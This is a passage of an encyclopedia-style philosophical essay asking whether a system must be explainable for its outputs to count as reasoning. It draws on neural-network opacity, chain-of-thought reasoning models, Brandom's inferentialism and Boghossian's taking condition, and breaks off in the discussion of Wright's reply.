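# Whether a system must be explainable for its outputs to count as reasoning

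## What the dispute is about

Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether a system must be explainable for its outputs to count as reasoning. The question matters most for neural networks, the programs behind current AI, because they solve hard problems in ways that even their developers cannot follow. It also arises with people, as an example from school arithmetic shows.

Someone asks three people whether 391 is a prime number, meaning a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. All three correctly say no. The first checks a printed list of the primes below 1,000 and sees that 391 is missing. The second relies on a hunch. The third tries small primes in turn, gets a remainder with 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, and finds that 17 × 23 = 391.

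Nobody could tell the three apart by their answers, yet most people would say that the factor-finder reasoned about the number and the guesser did not. The table reader is harder to classify. Going from "this list is complete and 391 is not on it" to "391 is not prime" is a step from information to a conclusion, but the information is about a list, and whoever compiled the list did the arithmetic.

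Follow-up questions show how the three differ. When asked for a number that divides 391, only the factor-finder has one ready. The table reader cannot answer for 1,003, which is past the end of the list, but the factor-finder can repeat the procedure and get 17 × 59. The guesser can only guess again when asked about 397, which looks much like 391 but is prime.

Such questions have their limits. Someone with a longer table that also listed divisors could answer more of them. And the guesser, when pressed for a reason, could do the division on the spot and reply "17 × 23". The *grounds* of a conclusion are the considerations on which someone actually based it, as opposed to those they offer afterwards. The division proves that 391 is not prime, but it was not among the guesser's grounds because it played no part in the original answer. That answer was an *intuition*, a judgment that someone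 reaches without steps they can state.

### The argument on the page and the step in the thinker

The word "reasoning" can refer to a piece of writing or to something that happens in a thinker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) finds the same ambiguity in the word "argument", which can mean an activity or its product. The product can be valid or invalid, while the activity takes time and can succeed or fail. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument* makes a similar distinction between a person's movement of mind from one proposition to another and the argument that those two propositions make up.

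If two of the three respondents copied the line "17 × 23 = 391, so 391 is not prime" from the third, it would be equally valid on all three sheets, but it would not show how any of them had arrived at the answer.

The dispute is about what the process of reasoning requires beyond a minimal sense that all sides can accept. In that sense, reasoning is arriving at a conclusion from other information by steps that bear on the conclusion, and an inference is a single such step, from premises to a conclusion. The minimal sense does not require correctness, because a person who divides carefully but slips once seems to have reasoned badly, which is still reasoning. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, an essay on the current state of the question, describes reasoning as arriving at a *sound* conclusion by steps that logically follow from each other, which would exclude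 that person.

Boghossian gives the psychological process of inference a central role in *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility*. He thinks a prominent philosopher was misguided to remark that inference belongs to the "context of discovery" (how someone came by a belief) and that the theory of knowledge need only cover the "context of justification" (what supports the belief). If the remark is right, the guesser who writes down the factors afterwards has supplied everything that matters.

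Writers also disagree about where reasoning comes from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a widespread view that reasoning is private thought and argument is its related but distinct public counterpart. Others hold that reasoning is largely the practice of public argument turned inward, which gives them some grounds to expect a close tie between reasoning and giving reasons. The more common view leaves open whether that tie exists.

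### Networks, language models and reasoning models

A neural network is a program made of many simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the sum. The numbers the units compute for an input are the network's activations. Training sets the weights automatically by changing them whenever the network makes a mistake on its training data, and the largest networks have hundreds of billions of connections (Fleisher 2022, *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*).

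A language model is a neural network that takes text and computes the probability of each possible next word or piece of a word. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network on the longer text, repeating this until the answer is complete.

A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes before its final answer. In 2022, as Quanta Magazine recounts, researchers found that models did better on simple logic and math problems if the prompt contained worked examples or just asked the model to think step by step. Each new word depends on all the text so far, so the chain can serve as scratch paper. To look for factors of 391, a model might write out the trial divisions one by one and then answer.

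A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, is usually considered the first. Kempt and Lavie (2026) describe this training in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning*. Developers often begin with problems that have detailed human-written solutions, and the model learns to imitate their format. They then use reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The score may come from a second model that has learned which solutions people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, from software that checks the final answer or the steps. If the software checks only the answer, the score does not directly reward steps that describe how the model reached it. Experiments are needed to determine whether the model actually based its answer on the written steps.

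Calling a system a "reasoning model" does not settle whether it reasons. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, argues that in research on language models the word "reasoning" has come to describe a format of output rather than a logical process. Existing definitions do not help much. One survey that Højer examines counts as "informal reasoning" an approach that relies on intuition, experience and common sense, which might include guessing. Højer would rather drop the word and measure consistency, which amounts to asking a model many follow-up questions. The measures are how far the model's probabilities shift when a problem is reworded without changing its logic, and how much probability it assigns to a conclusion given the premises.

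Outsiders often cannot read a model's chain of thought. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI has not published the raw chains of its reasoning models since 2024, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have adopted the same policy.

### Why full access still leaves a network opaque

Fleisher distinguishes three kinds of opacity. A system may be secret, the people it affects may lack the technical knowledge to understand it, or its own developers may be unable to say why it does what it does, even though they know how its units work, how they connect and how the system was trained. Publication would end the secrecy and teaching would help with the lack of knowledge, but neither would help the developers. In the sense that matters for the dispute, a system is *opaque* when people cannot account for its particular outputs even with full access to its code and numbers.

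In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard asks what makes these networks opaque. Writers have blamed five properties. The networks are very large, they compute with continuous quantities, and they are nonlinear, which means roughly that their outputs do not change in simple proportion to their inputs. Their internal parts have no assigned meaning, and the networks learn from small batches of data, in an order that affects the result. Søgaard adds each property to a model that everyone finds transparent, such as a small decision tree (a nested series of if-then questions), to see whether the model becomes opaque.

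Size can make a system hard to explain. For example, a program might classify film reviews by weighing favourable words against unfavourable ones. Its output is easy to explain when four words outweigh two. As reviews get longer, the arithmetic stays just as simple, but there are soon more relevant words than anyone can hold in mind. Nonlinearity alone doesn't make a system hard to explain, because small decision trees are nonlinear and people follow them easily.

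A separate problem is that the order of training hides how the weights came from the training data, even in a network with only two weights, whose computation anyone could follow. Søgaard calls this training-opacity, as distinct from inference-opacity, which is the inability to say why an input leads to an output. "Inference" here is the engineers' term for running a trained model.

Søgaard has no proof that size is the only source of inference-opacity, but offers the bold empirical hypothesis that no small model is inference-opaque. Fleisher puts more weight on the parts of a network that have no assigned meaning. It is often unclear what a given unit or layer contributes, and even if developers found out which features of the world a network tracks, those features might look arbitrary to a human being. Both accounts can be right, because a patient person could work out what an unlabelled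 unit does in a small network, but nobody can do so for every unit in a network with billions of weights.

Suppose a large network is asked whether 391 is prime and outputs "not prime". Every multiplication behind that output is explicit, and Søgaard points out that one could in theory print them all. A clerk with enough time could use the printout to reproduce the output exactly, but would still not know whether the network had stored the answer, responded to a superficial likeness between 391 and other numbers that are not prime, or in some form divided by 17. Søgaard argues that people are more opaque than networks, since nobody has such a printout for a brain.

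### What "explainable" means, and what it is for

In one sense, a system is explainable if it can state the grounds for its outputs, as the factor-finder can and the guesser cannot. *Deep Learning and Artificial General Intelligence* (Świechowski, 2022) uses roughly this sense when it argues that anything with general intelligence should be able to justify its decisions much as people do.

"Explainable" can also mean that outsiders can find out the grounds for a system's decisions. Fleisher calls a system explainable when it comes with an explanation that enables the people concerned to understand why it made a decision. The explanation may come from a separate, simpler program, and the system itself need not be able to state anything.

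The weakest reading of the requirement is that an output must have grounds, whether or not anyone can find them. This reading makes sense only if a thinker can make an inference without being able to report it, which some philosophers believe is possible. According to *Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems* (2025), inference requires neither conscious access nor language, so unconscious processes in people, other organisms and perhaps some artificial systems could perform it.

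The example shows how the readings differ. A factor-finder who loses the power of speech can no longer state the grounds for the answer, but anyone can read them off the scratch paper. If the paper burns and the factor-finder forgets the episode, nobody can recover the grounds, although the answer did rest on a division. How strict an explainability requirement is depends on what its defender means by "explainable". If the word means only that grounds exist, nearly everyone who thinks of reasoning as a process will accept the requirement, but it won't help decide whether opaque networks reason. The controversial thesis is that someone must be able to give the grounds.

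People want explainability for different purposes, which are easy to confuse. The strongest claim is that explainability is part of what reasoning is, so an output does not count as reasoned if nobody can give the grounds for it.

A weaker claim is that explainability is evidence of reasoning. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), on the admission test for American law schools, uses the chain of thought this way: it is supposed to show which answers a model reached by reasoning and which it "merely arrived at". On this view, reasoning and its evidence can each occur without the other, like an infection and a fever, so an opaque system might reason without leaving any sign that people can read.

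A separate claim is that responsible use requires explainability. Fleisher lists the practical problems opacity causes: developers find it harder to correct a system's errors, and people find it harder to contest a decision, seek recourse or do better next time. These problems arise whether or not the system reasons. An opaque credit-scoring formula that nobody believes can reason would cause them too, and someone convinced that a network reasons might still refuse to let it decide on loans. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued for knowing the process when she told Quanta Magazine that one wants "the right answer for the right reason, so you can trust these things". Her argument would hold even if reasoning did not require explainability.

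The dispute proper concerns the strongest claim, and there are three main positions on it.

The *explainability requirement* is the view that an output is reasoned only if someone can give its grounds. Świechowski comes close to this view in observing that when people cannot explain a decision, they call it instinct, impulse or intuition. The *behavioural view* is that the right pattern of actual and possible responses is enough. Kempt and Lavie suggest this when they write that reasoning "can, in fact, be purely behavioral". The *process view* is that the right kind of internal process is enough, whether or not anyone can explain it. *Inferential Transitions* (Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum 2017) gives one account of such a process, in which rules built into the architecture of a cognitive system guide transitions between mental representations.

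A network might correctly identify whether any number people try, such as 391, 397 or 1,003, is prime, and list the divisors of those that are not, even though nobody can decipher its workings. The network is reasoning under the behavioural view. Under the process view, whether it is reasoning depends on what those workings are. Under the explainability requirement, it is not reasoning, at least while nobody can give the grounds for its answers.

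## The view that a reasoner must be able to state its grounds

The nearest thing to a direct argument for the explainability requirement comes from Świechowski, who offers it as one of five reasons why deep neural networks were not ready to produce general intelligence. In numbered steps, it runs:

1. When people solve a complex task that takes intelligence, they can explain their thinking and justify what they decided.
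2. On the rare occasions when they cannot, they call the decision instinct, impulse or intuition.
3. Anything with general intelligence should be able to justify its decisions in a similar way.
4. Deep neural networks cannot, because they are large numerical functions that do not work with explainable concepts, and the tools for explaining them give only limited information, such as which features of an input mattered most.
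5. So deep neural networks, as they stand, fall short of general intelligence.

The third premise rests on a comparison with people. Definitions of general intelligence usually measure a system against human performance, and people can generally justify what they do. But people also sleep and forget, and nobody makes those a condition of intelligence. The comparison supports the premise only if the ability to justify decisions is part of what makes people intelligent.

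The third and fourth premises also use "explainable" in different senses. The third requires the system to justify itself, while the fourth refers to tools that outsiders use to study a system. A network could be explainable in either sense without being explainable in the other.

The conclusion is about general intelligence, not reasoning. Świechowski discusses reasoning separately and makes a different complaint, that networks handle new cases by their similarity to training examples, while people bring in information from outside the task. In a photograph, a hollow crater lit from one side looks much like a raised one lit from the other. A person who notices the time of day printed on the picture can work out where the sun was, and so which kind of crater it is. The complaint is that a network would not use the printed time. That complaint would stand even if the person could not explain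 the answer afterwards.

The argument also dates from 2022, two years before the first reasoning models, which can write a justification for an answer when someone questions it. So some networks now offer justifications, although it remains open whether these give the grounds of the answer.

Świechowski also does not hold that networks work by intuition. Elsewhere in the same paper, Świechowski uses "intuition" to mean finding a rough but good answer very quickly, and argues that networks lack it because they must finish their whole computation before giving any output. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel comes closer to the idea that networks work by instinct. The documentation of his Hyperon system, quoted by Fenoglio (2026) in *Asymmetric Communication*, describes language models as "a sort of reflexes, instincts, or skills" for a separate reasoning engine to control.

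The argument that opaque outputs are intuition and not reasoning needs another premise, which depends on what "intuition" means. If it means a judgment whose steps the judge cannot state, then a network that cannot state its steps has intuitions by definition, if it judges at all. The conclusion that it does not reason requires the premise that nobody can reason without being able to state the steps. This is the explainability requirement itself, so the argument cannot support it. If "intuition" means a judgment reached without any steps, then it does exclude reasoning, but the argument needs the premise that a system that cannot state its steps did not take any. That is a factual claim and may be false.

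A defender of the requirement therefore needs an argument that giving reasons is part of reasoning itself. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars and those who built on his work offer one.

### Making a claim as taking on a commitment

Sellars thought that to call a state knowledge is to place it in what he called the logical space of reasons, rather than to describe how it came about. You On AI's *The Space of Reasons* quotes him as explaining this space in terms of "justifying and being able to justify what one says". A thermometer's reading has causes, but the thermometer can't justify it. Sellars's remark is about knowledge, and someone could reason badly and end up knowing nothing, so his idea applies to reasoning in general only if it covers every claim, including mistaken ones.

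Brandom (2018), in *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism*, starts from how little it takes to classify things. A chunk of iron classifies its surroundings by rusting in some and not in others. A parrot trained to squawk "That's red" at red things classifies them too, perhaps without ever making a mistake. Brandom denies that the parrot describes anything as red, because it does not know that red things are coloured or that they cannot be wholly green.

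A person, like the parrot, can apply a label correctly without understanding it. Brandom imagines a wand that lights up when someone points it at anything "grivey". The user finds that cats and doorknobs are grivey and that dogs and microphones are not, and could go on labelling things correctly for ever without knowing what it means for a cat to be grivey. Coloured stickers on boxes in an attic are just as uninformative until the person clearing it learns that red means "discard" and green means "keep". Drawing on Sellars, Brandom concludes that a label becomes a description only when something follows from applying it.

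On Brandom's account, making a claim means taking on a *commitment*. The speaker may or may not have an *entitlement* to it, which is roughly the right to make the claim given the reasons available, and others can always ask whether the speaker is entitled to it. Understanding a claim means knowing what it commits the speaker to, what would entitle them to it and what it rules out. In what Brandom calls *scorekeeping*, people in a conversation keep track of who has which commitments and entitlements.

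Suppose Ruth tells Omar that 397 is not prime. She now has a commitment on her score, and Omar may hold her to it. He asks why, and she replies that 3 divides it. If she is entitled to that claim, it entitles her to the first. Omar points out that the digits of 397 add up to 19, and that 3 divides a number only if it divides the sum of its digits. Ruth agrees. This is incompatible with her reason, so she loses her entitlement to both the reason and the claim that rested on it. Her commitment to the claim stays on her score until she withdraws it, and she could still look for another reason. She withdraws it instead. If she tells someone tomorrow that 397 is not prime, Omar can object that she withdrew the claim.

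Omar could also have passed Ruth's claim on to a friend, who could have used it as a premise and sent any questions back to Ruth. The parrot's squawk can lead a listener to conclude that something red is nearby, but Brandom points out that a light sensor could do the same. The listener depends only on the reliable link between squawks and red things.

This account gives a reason to require explainability. If drawing a conclusion means taking on a commitment, then something that cannot respond to requests for reasons has not drawn a conclusion. But the account fits the requirement less closely than it first appears.

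Brandom holds that people must be able to tell in practice what follows from what before they can have words like "if" and "then" for saying so. Until they have those words, following an inference is "something we do, not something we can at that point say". A speaker may therefore reason well without being able to state the principle behind the reasoning, as long as they can offer one claim in support of another.

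On Brandom's account, Ruth's entitlement to her claim depends on whether her reason supports it, and Omar need not find out whether that reason led her to it. The guesser's later reply, "17 × 23", would therefore meet the challenge, although the division was not among the guesser's grounds. Anyone who thinks a reasoner must be able to give the actual grounds has to add that condition to the account.

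### Whether language models take part in the practice

The parrot fails because it cannot go from "That's red" to any other claim, whereas a language model will readily write that a red thing is coloured and cannot be wholly green. Arai and Tsugawa (2024) argue in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* that Brandom's theory suits these systems because it explains meaning through the inferences and norms of language users, not through mental states. One can therefore apply it to a model while staying neutral on whether the model has a mind or intentions. They find a source of norms in the stage of training that uses people's ratings of a model's outputs. They also acknowledge significant tensions between the theory and the way networks process language.

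Critics mostly accept that models produce the right moves, but deny that the models themselves make them. According to Fenoglio, a model generates candidate moves and only people keep score. People decide whether an output is correct and answer for the consequences of acting on it, and an output that nobody takes up has no standing. More capable models would not change this, because taking on a commitment means having a position in a practice whose members can challenge and sanction one another. Fenoglio says explicitly that no behaviour could satisfy this criterion. The paper leaves open whether future institutions could give an AI system such a position.

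This claim is easier to accept for responsibility than for reasoning. A signature is binding only if the signer has the legal standing to sign, no matter how well others can copy it. But if standing also determined who reasons, two systems could go through the same steps and only the one an institution held to account would be reasoning. Fenoglio limits the claim to reasoning "in the normative sense", so a system that no one holds to account could still reason in another sense, by reaching conclusions through steps that bear on them.

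Another objection concerns how models are trained. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, distinguishes following a rule from merely conforming to a pattern. Children learn to talk among people who treat what they say as right or wrong and expect them to answer for it. Training adjusts a model towards likely sequences of words, so Sambrotta concludes that the model's outputs only simulate assertions. They are not assertions by proxy, since there is usually no identifiable person on whose behalf they are made. They also differ from a small child's first attempts at assertion, since the child is already partly sensitive to what follows from what, while the model is sensitive only to which words tend to go together.

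That description fits training on text better than it fits the later training of reasoning models, in which software can reward a correct solution even if its wording is unusual. Sambrotta could answer that a reward does not make a model answerable for anything. But the objection would then rest on accountability again, and the point about statistics would add nothing to it.

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, thinks that models lack respect for the listener. People typically pass on knowledge by cooperating, and a cooperative speaker respects the listener by giving proper weight to what the listener is trying to find out and acting on it. This respect calls for respect in return, because someone who accepts it and gives none back is free-riding. So if models respected people in this way, people would owe them the same respect. Almotahari holds that people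 owe models no such respect, and infers that present models do not have it for people, cannot cooperate and therefore cannot assert anything.

The obvious reply is that listeners learn just as much whether a person or a computer is speaking. Almotahari quotes Freiman and Miller, who ask why an airport loudspeaker announcement should be an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does. One could call the computer's version a "quasi-assertion" and otherwise treat it the same way. Almotahari answers that if a quasi-assertion depends on cooperation, models cannot make one, and if it doesn't, it passes on knowledge in a different way from the one people typically use.

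Even if this argument succeeds, it is about assertion. A swindler who has no respect for the victims may still reason very well when planning a fraud. Almotahari would say that deceptive speech is possible only against a background of cooperation, but showing that the swindler's private planning also depends on that background would require a further argument.

In *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go further than any of these critics and argue that language models' outputs have no meaning, because a speaker's intentions are needed to fix what words mean. If they are right, a model's chain of thought contains no premises or conclusions until a reader supplies them.

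Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, replies that such arguments take one theory's account of fully developed adult speech and make it a requirement for language. A two-year-old who says "want" and points at a cookie communicates without elaborate intentions about what the listener will recognise. An official who pronounces a couple married relies on the role and the ceremony. Leighton therefore separates responsiveness to norms from ownership of them. A model shows responsiveness when it writes that the capital of France is Paris, since readers can infer that Paris is in France and rule out Lyon, and the model adjusts when someone corrects it. Ownership would mean treating the claim as a commitment for which others can hold it accountable, and Leighton agrees that models lack this. The philosopher Pete Wolfendale takes a similar middle position. According to Belshaw's *LLMs are "in the game, even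 if they're not strictly playing it"*, Wolfendale compares a model's outputs to rumours, which nobody in particular intends but which people can still interpret, question and trace.

If the dispute is about ownership, one might look for ownership in how a model responds to a challenge. Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, tried this in a single conversation in November 2025, asking Anthropic's Claude Sonnet whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. The first answer favoured regulation over a ban, partly because such companions can give lonely people "genuine comfort". Muhammad then asked the model to reconsider, using more loaded terms such as "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". The second answer adopted these terms but still favoured regulation over a ban, by analogy with social media, which governments regulate but do not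 ban. It did not explain why exploitation of this kind should call only for regulation.

The premise of the third prompt was that long-term studies had found that AI companions increase social withdrawal and worsen mental health. Claude wrote that this would contradict the benefits it had described, and that prohibition would become easier to defend if the harm were severe and widespread. It never said that it was withdrawing the claim about comfort. Muhammad concludes that the model was better at describing a revision than at making one.

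This evidence is thin because it comes from one conversation with one model, and the studies were hypothetical, so writing "if the data showed" was arguably correct. Muhammad considers the objection that many people would have hedged in the same way, and replies that a person belongs to a practice whose members can later hold them to what they said, while nothing binds Claude to its earlier answers. But if that difference decides the matter, the model could not have passed, even with a clean withdrawal in its third answer. The argument then rests on the same appeal to standing as Fenoglio's, and the test adds little to it.

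The lack of accountability matters in practice whether or not it bears on reasoning. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) describes how readers base their own conclusions on claims that a model has stated more strongly than their support allows, while the source of the error is never held accountable.

### The moral and legal demand for reasons

People subject to automated decisions often want reasons for them, and the European Union's data protection regulation partly meets this demand by giving them access to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, notes that lawyers disagreed about whether this amounts to a right to explanation, and asks what such an explanation must contain.

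Whether an explanation is useful depends on what people want it for. Suppose a bank's software turns down a mortgage application, and the bank tells the applicant that a longer loan history would have changed the result. This can help the applicant do better next time, but it does not show whether the decision was fair. The software might use loan history as a sign of responsible borrowing or simply because it goes with being wealthy. To judge fairness, the applicant needs to know why loan history counted, and Taylor doubts that an automated system has such reasons. Asking for them treats the system as a rational being, which is like asking a cloud to explain why it rained. Taylor recommends examining outcomes instead, such as whether the decisions consistently favour the rich.

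The need for an explanation, like the other practical problems of opacity, arises whether or not the bank's software reasons. If the bank replaced the software with a short published table of points, applicants could have a full explanation of every decision, but nobody would think the table reasons. So the case for a right to explanation does not support the explainability requirement.

The two demands also call for different standards. Taylor considers whether an explanation that is available in principle would be enough, and rejects the idea because actual people need explanations for their own purposes. That objection does not apply to a theory of what reasoning is. Similarly, if explanations were extremely expensive, that would weaken the case for a right to them, but it could not change whether a system had reasoned.

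Different kinds of explanation are easily confused, as medicine shows. Taylor cites the philosopher Alex London's point that many clinical recommendations have strong evidence behind them but are not well explained. A doctor who prescribes a drug because trials show that it works can state the grounds for the prescription without knowing how the drug works. The doctor does not need to explain the drug's effect to meet the explainability requirement.

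### From "cannot state its grounds" to "has none"

A reasoner can have grounds that it is unable to state, as the example of the factor-finder who lost the power of speech shows. Being unable to state grounds may still be evidence that a reasoner has none. This evidence is stronger the more likely the reasoner would be to state its grounds if it had any.

An adult who has just done a long division can nearly always say so. Suppose, for illustration, that people who did the division fail to state their grounds 5% of the time, that guessers fail 90% of the time, and that the two groups are equally common. Someone who fails then has a probability of only 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.90), or about 5%, of having done the division. A network whose only possible outputs are "prime" and "not prime" will always fail to state its grounds, whether it in some form divided or only guessed. Its failure is therefore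 no evidence of which it did, and if the two were equally likely at the start, the probability that it divided stays at 50%. Even for people, the assumed 5% failure rate may be too low, since psychologists have found that people often misreport why they reached a conclusion.

A defender can reply that a consideration its owner cannot put forward is a cause of the conclusion and not a reason for it, so the requirement was never about evidence. A pattern of activations may lead a network to output "not prime", but nobody can challenge the pattern or show the network that it conflicts with something else the network accepts. This reply uses Brandom's account well, and it explains why a hidden computation might fail to be reasoning however reliable it is. But it has trouble with the speechless factor-finder, whose division on the scratch paper is a series of claims that anyone can check. It is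 hard to believe that the division stopped being reasoning when the factor-finder lost the ability to speak.

The defender might make an exception for such cases by requiring only that a reasoner can *normally* give grounds. But this would count hunches as reasoning, because people who can normally give grounds also have hunches. The exception has to apply only when the person could have given the grounds for this particular conclusion if speech had not failed. That is true of the factor-finder and not of the guesser because the factor-finder did the division. The ability to state the grounds then depends on the process that produced the conclusion, and a defender of the process view will ask why the process was not enough by itself.

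A defender of this view could instead let someone other than the reasoner state the grounds. Then an output that a network produces this year might not count as reasoned now but count as reasoned in ten years, when researchers have better tools, even though the original computation hasn't changed. The defender can avoid this by requiring only that someone *could* find the grounds, given enough time and skill. But that comes close to requiring only that grounds exist, which defenders of the process view already accept.

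One could also drop the demand that a reasoner be able to state its grounds but keep the idea behind it. The difference between the factor-finder and the guesser might be that the factor-finder saw the division as showing that 391 is not prime and concluded it for that reason, whether or not anyone could put this into words. This is roughly Boghossian's taking condition, which is a requirement on what happens inside the thinker.

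## Whether inference requires seeing one's premises as support

Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, argues that people infer something only if they take their premises to support it and draw the conclusion for that reason. He calls this the *taking condition*. Suppose someone's belief that 17 × 23 = 391 triggers the belief that 391 is not prime, but they don't see how the two are connected. The second belief is true and follows from the first, but on this view the person has not inferred it.

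The condition turns the explainability requirement inward: thinkers must grasp the support for themselves, but nobody need be able to explain it.

Boghossian adapts the idea from the logician Gottlob Frege, who described inferring as making a judgment because we are aware of other truths that justify it. On Frege's wording, nobody could infer anything from a false premise or draw a conclusion that the premises fail to justify. Boghossian wants to allow for bad reasoning, so he requires only that thinkers believe their premises and take them to support the conclusion.

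### What the condition is meant to exclude

One belief can cause another without any inference. In an example that Boghossian borrows from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, a man believes that he sees Aline, which makes him drop his coffee. The coffee stains his shirt, and he comes to believe that his shirt is stained. His belief about Aline helps explain his belief about the shirt, but he did not infer one from the other.

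The causal chain in this story runs through the spilled coffee, but Boghossian argues that a more direct link would not be enough for inference either. He describes a habitual depressive in whom the thought "I am having so much fun" regularly and immediately causes the thought that there is so much suffering in the world. This is not an inference, Boghossian explains, because the man does not take his own fun to be evidence of suffering.

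Taking one's premises to support a conclusion cannot be all that separates inference from mere association, because, as Boghossian admits, the taking could also cause a belief in the wrong way. In *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, Smithies describes a depressive man who mistakenly takes his own enjoyment to be evidence of widespread suffering. This triggers, by mere association, the belief that he is the King of Spain. If the taking can trigger that belief by association, it can trigger the belief about suffering in the same way. The man would then satisfy the taking condition without having inferred anything.

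The condition covers only some of what people call inference. Boghossian sets aside fast, automatic processing, such as detecting that one object is farther away than another. He is concerned with reasoning in which a person is aware, or can become aware, of why they move from one belief to the next. In his main example, he wakes up and recalls that it rained last night. He knows that if it rained, the streets are wet, so he concludes that the streets are wet and chooses his shoes accordingly. This takes hardly any effort, but he regards it as something he does to work out what his other beliefs support.

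He also argues that the condition explains why a mathematician should be troubled to learn that an inference made its conclusion only probable, while a scientist need not be. They took their premises to provide different kinds of support. It also explains why no ordinary person could infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the basic axioms of arithmetic, even if it follows from them. Without a proof in between, nobody can see that it follows. Defenders also use a puzzle from Hlobil's *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference*. It would be absurd to say, "It rained, so the streets are wet, but the rain is no reason to think so." If inferring involves taking the rain to be a reason, the speaker has contradicted themselves.

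### The regress

The trouble starts with the question of what taking is. If it is a further belief, the rain example runs as follows:

1. The thinker believes that it rained (A) and that if it rained, the streets are wet (B). The conclusion is that the streets are wet (Z).
2. The thinker must also take A and B to support Z. Suppose this is a belief, C: if A and B are true, then Z is true.
3. The thinker must draw Z because of C. The obvious way to use C is as another premise, so the thinker now has to infer Z from A, B and C.
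4. That is an inference too, so the thinker must take A, B and C to support Z. This is a new belief, D: if A, B and C are true, then Z is true.
5. Using D requires a belief E, and so on. The thinker never reaches Z.

Lewis Carroll published a version of this puzzle in 1895. A similar regress threatens because the thinker must have acquired C somehow. If the thinker inferred it, that inference needed its own taking belief, which the thinker must also have acquired.

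A premise differs from a background belief in that the thinker bases the conclusion on it. Replying that C is only a background belief therefore relies on the notion of basing, which a theory of inference is supposed to explain. Boghossian then considers whether taking could be an intellectual seeming, or how things strike the mind. For example, it can still seem to people that there are more whole numbers than even numbers long after they have learned otherwise. Seemings have the advantage that, unlike beliefs, they need no justification, but Boghossian could not see how a seeming would justify the step to Z without another inference.

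Another proposal, which does without any state of taking, is that the rain was the thinker's reason if the thinker would cite it when asked. This is close to the idea that reasoners must be able to state their grounds. Boghossian rejects the proposal. He accepts that what people would say may be "very good evidence" of their reasons, but he argues that a reason must have helped to cause the conclusion at the time, and that being ready to cite something does not make it a cause.

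He finds it more promising to think of inference as following a rule. People who follow the rule "answer every email at once" treat the arrival of an email as a reason to reply, so taking seems to come with rule-following. But the rule guides them through an inference: they know what it requires, notice that an email has arrived and conclude that they must answer it. If every inference consists in following a rule, this one does too, and the regress returns.

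Following a rule is more than a disposition to act as the rule prescribes, because the rule is supposed to explain that disposition. A person could also be disposed to think a conclusion after thinking its premises without taking the premises to support it. An automatic mechanism outside the thinker's awareness could apply the rule, but then the conclusion would simply come to the thinker. A fully rational person would have to ask whether to accept it, and answering that question takes conscious reasoning.

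Boghossian must either give up the ordinary notion of reasoning or accept that people follow rules in thought although nobody can analyse how. He chooses the second, and acknowledges that this makes it hard to see what natural process inference could be.

Six years later, in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (2018), Boghossian was more hopeful about both regresses. He now held that the most basic takings come from seemings, so thinkers need not infer them. He compares the way a taking leads to a conclusion to the way a tennis player's intention to hit a backhand if the ball comes to the left, and a forehand if it comes to the right, guides the stroke without the player having to infer anything. Smithies doubts this. He argues that the player hits a backhand because the general intention combines with the belief that this ball is coming to the left, which looks like an inference too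 quick to be conscious.

### Quick inferences and children's inferences

Boghossian also grades inferences by how explicit they are. In inference 2.0, a thinker considers a premise, asks what follows, takes a conclusion to follow, knows what makes it follow and draws the conclusion for that reason. People do this when they work out a proof. Inference 1.75 is the same, except that the thinker does not know which principle connects the premises to the conclusion. The rain example is inference 1.5, which is quick and effortless. Inference 1.25 occurs in children. For example, Jack, playing hide-and-seek, sees Jill's bicycle leaning against a tree. He thinks she would not have left it there if she were hiding behind that tree, so she must be behind another one. He may not yet be able to think that one thing follows from another.

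Boghossian concedes that he finds no explicit taking in inference 1.5 or 1.25, which together cover much of everyday reasoning. He concludes that the taking must be tacit. New phone users follow the instructions for unlocking the phone step by step, but after a while they unlock it while thinking about other things. He thinks the instructions still guide them, because they try to recall the steps when something goes wrong. He is also not worried that people notice no such state in themselves. In *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility*, he points out that someone looking around a room accepts many things about it without any distinctive experience of doing so.

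The phone comparison suits adults better than children. Phone users followed explicit instructions before the guidance became tacit, but Jack cannot have begun by learning explicitly that premises support conclusions, because he would have needed to infer things to learn it. Boghossian conjectures that children acquire a simple notion of "follows from" at about three or four, along with the distinction between appearance and reality, but says he does not know the research.

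Boghossian posits tacit taking mainly because people hold one another responsible for reasoning well or badly, as when a child is told "you mustn't jump to conclusions like that". He thinks this makes sense only if inferring is something people do and control. For the same reason, he excludes animals. The piping plover, a shore bird, pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators from its nest, but stops doing so for a particular animal that has proved harmless. The philosopher Hilary Kornblith counts this as reasoning, but Boghossian disagrees because he doubts that the bird could have done otherwise in the sense that responsibility requires.

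### Whether the condition can be dropped

Wright (2013), in *Comment on Paul Boghossian, "What is inference"*, accepts the regress argument and concludes that the taking condition should be rejected. Suppose the thinker is in a state that represents the premises as supporting the conclusion. If its content is general, covering every inference of a certain form, the thinker must infer that the present case falls under it. If its content concerns only this case, the thinker needs a new state for each of the countless inferences people can make, and must derive each state from something general, which is also an inference.

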